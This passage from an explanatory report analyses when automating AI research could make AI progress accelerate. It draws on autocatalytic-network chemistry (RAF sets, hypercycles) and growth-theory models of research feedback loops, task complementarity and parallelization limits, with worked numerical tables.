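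Half of the simulations contained a RAF set when each good catalysed about 5.5 production processes on average. In Kauffman's polymer model, it is enough for each molecule to catalyse one or two reactions. Hordijk and Kauffman attribute the difference to the number of ways to make each product. Many reactions can produce the same long polymer, but each good in the TAP network has only one production process. If that process has no catalyst, the good is excluded from the RAF set, along with everything that depends on it.

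The difference is larger when measured as the share of processes that are automated. With an average of 5.5 catalysts per process, only about one process in 245 has none, so an even chance of closure in this economy requires a catalyst for roughly 99.6 per cent of processes. In the polymer model with strings of up to 16 units, an even chance requires a catalyst for about 10 per cent.

When a RAF set appeared in the economic model, it usually covered almost the whole network. In one simulation with more catalysis, the first RAF set included 337 of the 405 goods that existed at that point, and six steps later it included almost all of the more than 1,100 goods. Removing a single production process from this final set usually had little effect, but removing any one of a few processes reduced it to almost nothing. A research network could likewise withstand most failures and still depend on a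 few tasks.

### An illustration with 20 tasks

A simple example with invented numbers isolates the effect of alternative routes. Suppose that a research cycle needs 20 tasks and that AI can do each one with probability p, independently of the others. The expected automated share, α, then equals p. If there is only one way to complete the cycle, AI can do all of it with probability p^20. This is 0.36 at p = 0.95, so the loop would probably stay open even with 95 per cent of tasks automated.

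Now suppose there are 50 independent routes to a better model, each with 20 tasks of its own. The chance that AI can complete every task on at least one route is 1 − (1 − p^20)^50. This is 0.04 at p = 0.7, 0.44 at p = 0.8 and above 0.99 at p = 0.9. The table gives the values of p needed for different chances of closure.

| Independent routes | p for a 10% chance | p for a 50% chance | p for a 90% chance |
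|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The critical density of automation therefore depends only weakly on the number of routes. Each tenfold increase in routes lowers the critical p by about 11 per cent.

Closure is far more likely when routes can exchange parts. Suppose a single cycle has 20 tasks, each task can be done by any of three methods, and AI masters each method with probability p. The chance of closure is then (1 − (1 − p)^3)^20, which is 0.58 at p = 0.7. At the same p, the chance was only 0.04 for the 50 separate routes, even though they contain 1,000 tasks and this cycle has only 60 methods. The cycle does better because its methods can be mixed, and three choices for each of 20 tasks give about 3.5 billion complete routes.

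So far we have assumed that every failure is independent. In practice, different routes may need some of the same tasks, such as deciding which small experiments justify a large training run. If AI cannot do a task that all routes need, every route fails. The next table keeps the 50 routes but makes some of the 20 tasks common to all of them.

| Shared tasks | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
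|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.44 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 20 | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

With one shared task, the chance of closure can never exceed p, however many routes there are. With five, it can never exceed p^5.

Correlation between tasks on the same route has the opposite effect. If one underlying ability decides whether AI can do all 20 tasks or none of them, a single route closes with probability p instead of p^20. At p = 0.95, this raises the chance from 0.36 to 0.95. If AI can do either every task on every route or none of them, the chance of closure is p, so it rises in a straight line and the sharp transition disappears.

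### How far the analogy holds

A general-purpose AI model makes such correlation likely, because it resembles a single catalyst for almost every reaction. The average f is then a poor guide, because the outcome depends on which tasks the model cannot do. The random networks of Kim and Sönmez fit this situation better than Kauffman's, because they account for how well each molecule matches each reaction. A stronger molecule is more likely to catalyze any reaction it matches at least partly, but strength makes no difference where the match is zero. By analogy, a better model could make many more tasks automatable at once and still leave a few to people.

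The number of tasks is partly arbitrary. Splitting each of the 20 tasks into two, with the same p for each half, would cut the chance of closure at p = 0.95 from 0.36 to 0.13, even though the work is the same. It is also unclear whether an AI system "can do" a task that it completes correctly only half the time. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) shows that any set of reactions that can be built up from food becomes a RAF set under some choice of catalysts. A lenient enough standard for automation could therefore make almost any research process count as closed.

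The definition of a RAF set doesn't require the set to produce anything in particular. A group of AI systems that only maintained its own test software could qualify without producing a better model. For runaway progress in AI research, the set also has to include the tasks that lead to more capable systems.

People also keep an incomplete loop running by doing the tasks that AI cannot, much as a reaction can happen slowly without its catalyst. But an uncatalysed reaction usually speeds up when more of its reactants are available, while a fixed staff can review only a limited number of results a day, no matter how many AI systems produce. If the one remaining human task takes a day, each cycle takes at least a day, even if AI does everything else instantly.

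Another difference concerns quantities, which the definition of a RAF set ignores. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* that, under mild conditions, every RAF set contains a part that could increase the amounts of all its members if its reactions ran at suitable rates. The proof does not show that the real rates are suitable. In AI research the limiting quantity may be chips, because an AI system occupies chips that could otherwise run experiments, whereas a chemical catalyst does not tie up the food supply.

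### Hypercycles and the speed of growth

Even a closed loop may grow slowly. The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied loops, which they called hypercycles, where the form of the reactions determines the speed of growth. Each molecule in a hypercycle copies itself and helps the next one copy itself, and the last helps the first (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016, *Hypercycle*).

An ordinary catalytic loop is a useful comparison. Suppose that n kinds of molecule form a ring and that each catalyses the production of the next from plentiful food. The output of each kind then depends only on the amount of the molecule before it. If all the amounts are equal and X is their total, the growth law is

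dX/dt = kX

where k is the strength of catalysis. Doubling the population doubles its growth, so growth is exponential.

In a hypercycle, making a new molecule takes both an existing copy to serve as a template and the molecule before it to serve as a catalyst. The rate depends on the product of the two amounts. With equal amounts again, the total follows

dX/dt = (k/n)X²

Doubling the population now quadruples its growth. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at time n/(kX₀), where X₀ is the starting total.

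Some molecules that copy themselves grow more slowly than exponentially. *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017) describes a case in which new copies stick to old ones in pairs and cannot be copied again until they separate. The total then grows at a rate proportional to its square root. The three growth laws correspond to φ = 0.5, φ = 1 and φ = 2 in the equation dA/dt = A^φ. In the table, A starts at 1 under each law, with the same initial growth rate.

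| Time | Square-root law | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite at time 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | |

These laws also change how competition works. Under exponential growth, a newcomer with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes an established rival. Hyperbolic growth favors the established rival, because a population's growth rate rises with its size. A hypercycle with a hundredth of its rival's population would need a rate constant more than a hundred times as high to catch up. Szostak and colleagues call this selection "once and for ever". If AI research had these kinetics and laboratories kept their discoveries to themselves, an early lead would be very hard to reverse.

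Eigen also came to believe that a general copying enzyme, which copies every molecule alike, would destroy the system. Useless molecules would multiply along with the useful ones, and nothing would keep the amounts in balance. This objection applies less to a general AI model, because a company can decide which tasks to use its chips for.

Hypercycles remain theoretical. In 2012 researchers built a network of RNA fragments that helped one another assemble, but Szostak and colleagues did not count it as a hypercycle. The equations also produce infinite growth only if food is unlimited.

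The way the exponent arises carries over to AI research. If AI researchers add to progress only through their numbers, and their numbers rise in proportion to progress, growth is exponential. If progress also makes each researcher more productive, two growing quantities multiply each other, as in a hypercycle, and growth can be hyperbolic. Duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lower the exponent in both cases. A fully closed research loop could therefore follow any of the three laws in the table.

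## Growth theory: when linked feedback loops accelerate

A closed research loop can slow down, grow steadily or accelerate. To tell which will happen, growth theorists work out how strongly each kind of progress speeds up every other kind, combine the effects, and check whether the total exceeds one.

### Jones's model of idea production

The calculation starts from Jones's equation, described earlier:

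dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is technology in general, while λ (the benefit of extra research labour) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) are as before. In an influential earlier model by Paul Romer, β was zero, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because the number of researchers had risen for decades without a matching rise in the growth rate.

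If β is positive, the growth rate is L^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction rise equally fast, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, a research staff that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 3 per cent a year. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, which Jones took as given.

But technology can also enlarge the population. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas about farming. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Ord cites a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which the population's growth rate rises with its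 size, which makes growth hyperbolic. This feedback loop ended once richer families began to have fewer children.

AI could restore the feedback loop from output to labour, because a company can add AI researchers by buying chips. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models with increasing returns generally produce explosive growth once people can enlarge the labour force by reinvesting output.

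### Why strengths multiply along a loop and add across loops

Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability to Jones's model as an input to research. More efficient algorithms yield a more capable AI model from the same chips, and a more capable AI model finds further improvements faster. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. For example, if one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.2 per cent, then one per cent more efficiency speeds up research by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per cent. If either elasticity were zero, the loop would contribute nothing.

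The loop's strength of 0.5 adds to the direct effect of efficiency on research. If the direct effect is 0.6, as in the earlier example, it leaves a gap of 0.4 below the threshold of one. Acceleration requires the ratio of the loop's strength to this gap to exceed one, and here it is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. For a fully automated laboratory in Jones's model, the loop's strength is λ and the gap is β, so the ratio is r = λ/β.

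AI capability has no natural unit, but the loop's strength doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If a new scale doubled every percentage gain in capability, the first elasticity would double and the second would halve, leaving their product unchanged. However, whether capability appears to accelerate does depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

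The link from efficiency to capability could weaken if the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. Once capability reaches that limit, the loop stalls until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected training runs to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if their chips were fixed.

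### Two sectors that accelerate only together

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the efficiency of training an AI model (A₁) from the efficiency of running one (A₂). Better training produces more capable researchers, while better running produces more copies of them, and both can help with either kind of research. The following illustration uses invented numbers:

dA₁/dt = A₁^0.6 × A₂^c

dA₂/dt = A₂^0.6 × A₁^c

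Each sector has an own-elasticity of 0.6, so neither could accelerate alone. The cross-elasticity c measures how much progress in one sector speeds up research in the other.

Suppose both efficiencies rise by one per cent. If c is 0.3, each sector's speed of improvement rises by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 per cent. This is less than the one per cent rise in its level, so both growth rates fall. If c is 0.5, each speed rises by 1.1 per cent, so both growth rates rise.

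These totals, 0.9 and 1.1, are the dominant eigenvalues of the table of elasticities:

| | Effect of 1% higher training efficiency | Effect of 1% higher running efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training improvements | 0.6% | c% |
| Speed of running improvements | c% | 0.6% |

When the sectors differ, a particular mix of gains raises each sector's speed by the same multiple of that sector's own gain. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, and the linked sectors can sustain acceleration if it is above one.

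If both efficiencies start at 1, each follows this path:

| Years elapsed | Other sector held fixed | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 16 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 45 | 613 | 10 billion |

With c = 0.5, both efficiencies become infinite at year ten.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a simpler test for two sectors. The pair accelerates if the product of the cross-elasticities exceeds the product of the two sectors' gaps, meaning how far each falls short of accelerating alone. Here both gaps are 0.4, so the product of the cross-elasticities must exceed 0.16. It is 0.09 when c = 0.3, which is too low, and 0.25 when c = 0.5, which is enough. Unequal cross-elasticities of 0.8 and 0.3 are also enough, because their product is 0.24.

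Two feedback loops never pass the test if only one speeds up the other, however strong the effect is. If training research speeds up running research with an elasticity of 2, but running research does not speed up training research, the product of the two elasticities is zero. Growth in running efficiency accelerates for a while, but growth in training efficiency keeps slowing, and eventually growth in running efficiency slows too.

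In practice, the links between feedback loops may be weak. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found easy improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This suggests that, for now, running more AI researchers does little for training research once the easy improvements are gone, though the experiment covered only one kind of task.

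### Automation in an innovation network

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), extends this approach to any number of research sectors. Their model is an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive.

Automation matters because it links sectors. If AI does part of the research in a sector, anything that increases the supply of AI labour also speeds up research there. For example, better software lets a given stock of chips run more AI chip designers, but it does not increase the number of human ones.

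A simplified network with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose human staff and spending on chips are fixed, so the supply of AI labour depends on the quality of software and hardware. Suppose also that AI labour and research effort have a Cobb–Douglas relationship, so that if AI does 5 per cent of a sector's tasks, 1 per cent more AI labour provides 0.05 per cent more research effort. Let λ be 1 in both sectors, and let β be 1 in software and 0.2 in hardware, where ideas get harder to find much more slowly.

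| Tasks that AI does | Software on software | Hardware on software | Software on hardware | Hardware on hardware | Dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All software research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All software research and 5% of hardware research | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 |

The middle columns give elasticities. "Hardware on software", for example, is the effect of better hardware on the speed of software research.

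Automating software research raises the effect of software on itself from 0 to 1, exactly offsetting the diminishing returns to software research. It also lets better chips speed up software research. But software doesn't yet speed up hardware research, so the eigenvalue only reaches the threshold of 1. Automating 5% of hardware research tasks then lets each sector speed up the other, which raises the eigenvalue above 1.

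Hardware has such a small β because of the historical record. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an estimate that each recent doubling of all the inputs to chip research came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which makes r about 5. They get about 4 after adjusting for the share of those inputs that is human thinking, the extra capability that more computing power brings, and declining returns. They put r for software at around 1, perhaps slightly higher. They expect r for chip production to be above 1, since twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and would probably also improve the technology.

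The r values of linked loops add up, so a combination of loops is more likely to accelerate than any one of them. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology, and 90 per cent once chip production is included. These figures are judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human limits. All three loops will be weaker than expected if greater intelligence turns out to be of little use in research.

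### When output pays for more research

So far we have assumed that spending on chips is fixed. But AI can raise economic output, and people can spend part of that output on more chips. These chips can train better models, run more AI researchers or carry out more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that economic growth generates data, which improves models further. A feedback loop through chips or data could be strong enough to cause acceleration even if AI never improved an algorithm.

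The same loop can operate inside a single company, with revenue in place of national output. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though their spending depends more on outside investment than on current revenue. The loop therefore depends partly on investors' expectations, so it could strengthen before a model earns anything or fail while models are still improving.

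Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine the economic loop with the links between research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh diminishing returns. A simplified condition with the same ingredients, for a human workforce of fixed size, is

f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃/s + f₄ > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: software research (1), hardware research (2), research into all other technology (3) and the production of goods and services (4). Each r is the return to research in that sector, and s is the share of national income that goes to labour. The first two terms are the research loops described above. The third represents general improvements in technology, which raise output and so pay for more chips. Dividing by s accounts for the ordinary machinery that extra output also pays for. The last term represents AI workers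 that raise output directly.

With illustrative values of r₁ = 1, r₂ = 5, r₃ = 0.3 and s = 0.6, and with AI doing the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.5f, so growth accelerates once f exceeds about 13 per cent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same threshold for their calibrated model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. The threshold is low because each automated task strengthens several loops at once, and it also depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption.

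In the simplified condition, automating a given share of hardware research counts five times as much as automating the same share of production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their column.

Automation would raise growth well before the threshold. As long as the human workforce grows, technology and output grow too, and the loops amplify that growth. The amplification increases as the total approaches one. In the calibrated model, automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate.

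### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation and does not predict when AI will reach it.

The simplified condition shows how much the 5 per cent can matter. With the illustrative values above, software research contributes 1 to the total and the other sectors add about 0.33. Hardware research accounts for three quarters of that 0.33. If the return to software research were 0.7, the total would be about 1.03. If it were 0.6, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not accelerate.

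Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn that many decades may pass before output diverges if the total is only just above one. The delay also depends on the initial growth rate, g. If growth speeds up according to an exponent φ above one, it becomes infinite after 1/((φ − 1)g) years. With φ = 1.1, this takes about nine years for a technology that initially triples every year, and about 330 years for an economy that initially grows at 3 per cent. The rapid pace of current AI progress therefore probably explains much of the simulation's short timescale.

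The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, enough AI labour can always make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive without this assumption if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Nothing would become infinite after six years, because each trip round the loop takes some minimum time. Rising growth rates are also weak evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the capability would outpace every exponential but still be finite at every date.

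### What the two eigenvalues measure

Jain and Krishna's model of catalytic networks, described earlier, also has a dominant eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues summarise all the loops in a network, and help that flows in only one direction does not affect either of them.

Jain and Krishna's table records only whether one molecule catalyses another, so its eigenvalue shows whether a loop exists. The entries in the economic table are elasticities, which can take any value. Loops usually exist there, because each sector's current technology usually affects its own further progress, and the eigenvalue shows whether they are strong enough for growth to accelerate.

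A catalytic eigenvalue above one does not imply that the growth rate increases. *Emergence and Growth of Complex Networks in Adaptive Systems* gives the example of four molecules in two overlapping loops, with an eigenvalue of 1.22. Their amounts eventually grow by 22 per cent a round, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Elasticities can also describe the same network. Production is proportional to the amounts of the catalysts, so raising every amount by one per cent raises all production by one per cent. The dominant eigenvalue of the elasticity matrix is therefore exactly one. Doubling the strength of every catalytic link would make the network grow faster without changing this eigenvalue.

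| Network | Catalytic eigenvalue | Eigenvalue of the elasticities |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of four molecules | 1 | 1 |
| Two overlapping loops | 1.22 | 1 |
| Two overlapping loops, links twice as strong | 2.44 | 1 |

Proportional catalysis therefore never gets past the threshold for acceleration. For a network's growth to accelerate, its production must rise more than proportionally when all its amounts increase together. A hypercycle meets this requirement because raising all its amounts by one per cent raises production by about two per cent.

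In AI research, the catalytic test depends on whether the AI systems can sustain the loop themselves, and the economic test depends on how the growth rate changes as they improve. A laboratory could pass either test and fail the other, as the earlier comparison of full and partial automation showed.

### How many researchers can work at once

The growth models above treat λ as a constant. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers always makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers using today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits. Some experiments can't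 start until others have finished, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid duplicating one another's work and to combine their results.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, a system that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more chips productively. What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

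- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Once the ceiling is reached, extra AI researchers add nothing, and the feedback loop depends on how fast research improves coordination. That speed is almost unknown, but Trammell suggests measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Progress could also speed up without more AI systems working in parallel, if each one becomes more intelligent.

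Ord reaches a similar outcome by a different argument. As AI takes over research, each cycle of the feedback loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially at a fast but constant rate, provided each cycle still improves it by the same percentage. Later, capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows. Growth would therefore accelerate only during the transition to machine speed.

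### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but it doesn't have to be good at medicine, management or most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities enter the condition for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

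Broad capabilities also accelerate if they keep responding to better algorithms as strongly as before, but that response could weaken. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency is 1.1, and each one per cent gain in efficiency reduces the responsiveness of broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues show that the two figures can be added, giving 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the growth of broad capabilities slows while algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

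This could happen because some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, and an AI system can learn from thousands of such measurements. Business strategies have no comparable test, and useful training data for them may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to include mathematics and software development, so it could still have large effects outside AI research.

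A narrow measure could even become infinite without runaway progress. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which goes to infinity as reliability on a fixed set of tasks reaches 100 per cent, even if the system can do nothing else. The same applies to the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples.

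Acceleration can also be limited to one part of the research. Suppose training requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient.

A narrow acceleration would also get less help from the economic loop. If the new capabilities earn little outside AI research, they do not pay for more chips, and the software loop has to pass the threshold without that money. This could change if narrow research led to a broader discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores that finds a way for models to learn from far less data and to keep learning while in use.

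## Growth theory: why no fixed share of automated tasks is the threshold

The 13 per cent threshold that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption that enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human work. Real research may be less flexible. If only people can decide which experiments to run, a laboratory whose AI writes code a million times faster still has to wait for those decisions. When tasks depend on one another like this, no fixed share of automated tasks short of 100 per cent can keep progress accelerating. Sustained acceleration then depends on how fast the share left to people shrinks as AI improves.

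### How the remaining human tasks limit research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model research as many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones limit total research output. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals one. If σ is above one, plentiful machines eventually make human researchers unnecessary, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if no further tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues see this explosive growth as a reason to treat σ below one as the natural case.

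Aghion and colleagues build on an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, but their share of the economy shrank, because their products became cheap and people spent more of their income on services that had hardly improved. Overall growth therefore came to depend more on the slow sectors. In the same way, the more research AI can do cheaply, the more the pace of progress depends on what is, in their words, "essential and yet hard to improve".

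It is possible to calculate the most that a given amount of automation can achieve. Let r be the amount of work on each task. Research capacity, R, is then a kind of average over all tasks:

R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose AI does a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited. With σ below one, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with infinite work adds zero to the average and no longer limits the total. The human tasks make up a share 1 − α. The whole staff, L, can now move to them, so each gets L/(1 − α) of work. Putting this into the formula gives

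R = [(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without AI, capacity would be L. Unlimited AI labour can therefore multiply it by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Automated share α | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

When σ is close to zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Automation then helps only by freeing staff for the remaining tasks, so automating 90 per cent of tasks puts ten times as many people on each one left. A higher σ raises the ceiling on capacity because abundant AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. Tadepalli (2026) proves in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that capacity can never exceed this ceiling, and uses 0.61 as a central value for σ.

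In Jones's equation, the pace of progress rises only with R^λ, so it rises more slowly than capacity when λ is below 1. If λ is 0.6, a 370-fold rise in capacity makes progress about 35 times as fast, and a 130,000-fold rise makes it about 1,200 times as fast.

### Why a fixed share eventually stops helping

AI labour is never unlimited, but a finite amount can bring research close to the ceiling. The next table holds α at 0.9 and σ at 0.61, and measures AI labour by the number of human researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do.

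| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Research capacity, as a multiple of the human-only level | Gain in capacity from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.89% |
| 100 | 68 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 210 | 0.31% |
| 1 million | 360 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 370 | 0 |

Under Cobb–Douglas, the last column would stay at 0.9 per cent in every row. The proportional effect of AI labour on research would not weaken, so a fixed share of automation could be enough to pass the threshold permanently. When tasks are complements, that effect shrinks as AI labour grows. A laboratory may accelerate for a while at 90 per cent automation, but its research capacity eventually stops rising while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues conclude that, in this case, a one-off rise in the automated share raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate.

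A permanent human bottleneck would rule out endless acceleration, but the temporary gain could still be large enough to transform AI. With β = 1 and a 35-fold faster pace, A has to rise 35-fold before the growth rate falls back to where it started. At 99 per cent automation, A has to rise about 1,200-fold.

The outcome changes if automation keeps spreading. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the same staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and with σ at 0.61 the ceiling rises by about 31 per cent a year. Aghion and colleagues show that such a process can sustain exponential growth with a fixed number of researchers. For growth to accelerate, the share of tasks left to humans has to shrink by a larger percentage each year. That could happen if better AI takes over tasks sooner, but in this version of their model the speed of automation doesn't depend on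 how good the AI is.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli makes the speed of automation part of the feedback loop. Simpler models measure all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, the amount of work that a given set of chips can do on those tasks.

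The human staff L and the stock of chips are fixed, and the company assigns both to tasks so as to get the most research done. Technology improves according to Jones's equation, with research capacity R in place of L. Apart from constants, the rest of the model is

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = A^η

Here A is the general level of AI technology and X is the supply of AI labour. If A rises by one per cent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent, and X grows by η per cent.

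Two limits apply to research capacity. It cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, which eventually grows by η per cent for each one per cent rise in A. Nor can it exceed the ceiling set by the human tasks. Replacing 1 − α by A^(−μ) turns that ceiling into L × A^(μ/(1−σ)), so it grows by μ/(1−σ) per cent. In the long run, capacity follows whichever limit rises more slowly. Multiplying each growth rate by λ, to allow for duplicated work, and dividing by β, to allow for harder ideas, gives two returns:

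efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Tadepalli proves that self-sustaining acceleration occurs if and only if both returns exceed one. If the lower return is one, the growth rate settles at a constant, and if it is below one, the growth rate falls towards zero. In this model, any self-sustaining acceleration also ends in divergence.

When η = 1, the efficiency return is λ/β, the same ratio that must exceed one in a fully automated laboratory. Partial automation adds the capability condition to this requirement.

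Gains in efficiency and gains in capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, but they have to wait for the people who do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do almost everything, but the laboratory's chips can run too few AI researchers, and each newly automated task spreads them more thinly. The laboratory is then like a country whose population has stopped growing while new ideas get harder to find.

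For example, let β = 1, λ = 0.6, σ = 0.6 and η = 2. The efficiency return is 1.2, which is enough. If μ is 0.5, the capability return is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, so growth eventually slows. If μ is 0.8, the capability return is 1.2 and growth eventually accelerates. The dividing line is at μ = 2/3, where each doubling of A removes about 37 per cent of the remaining human tasks.

The table follows these two cases and a third in which capability improves quickly but efficiency does not. Each laboratory starts with no automation and enough chips to supply as much labour as its staff. The entries give the growth rate of A relative to the start, with the automated share in brackets.

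| Level of A | η = 2, μ = 0.5 | η = 2, μ = 0.8 | η = 1, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| 10 | 0.49 (68%) | 0.96 (84%) | 0.41 (84%) |
| 100 | 0.29 (90%) | 1.37 (97.5%) | 0.16 (97.5%) |
| 10,000 | 0.10 (99%) | 3.38 (99.94%) | 0.03 (99.94%) |

All three laboratories pass 90 per cent automation, but growth is speeding up in only one of them at that point, so the automated share alone is not enough to identify it. Even in that laboratory, growth dips slightly at first, so a brief slowdown would not prove that the conditions had failed.

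Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's equations, α approaches one, but people still do some tasks at every finite level of A. Their share of tasks must keep falling, because the fixed ceiling would return if even one per cent of tasks stayed with people permanently. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion from the delayed-feedback model, in which the transition depends on the structure of the research loop and need not happen at any particular level of capability.

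The result depends on several simplifications. Tadepalli assumes that μ and η stay constant, although the last human tasks might be much harder to automate than the earlier ones. The model also counts AI's better-than-human skill at a task as extra efficiency on that task, so it leaves out the possibility that AI with exceptional judgement about research directions sets off an explosion. It uses chips only to run AI researchers, but experiments need chips too, and Cunningham and colleagues list data and computing power for experiments among the inputs that could weaken the loop. Tadepalli estimates that the capability return is probably well above one and the efficiency return is close to one, so limits on computing could decide the outcome.

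### Weak links

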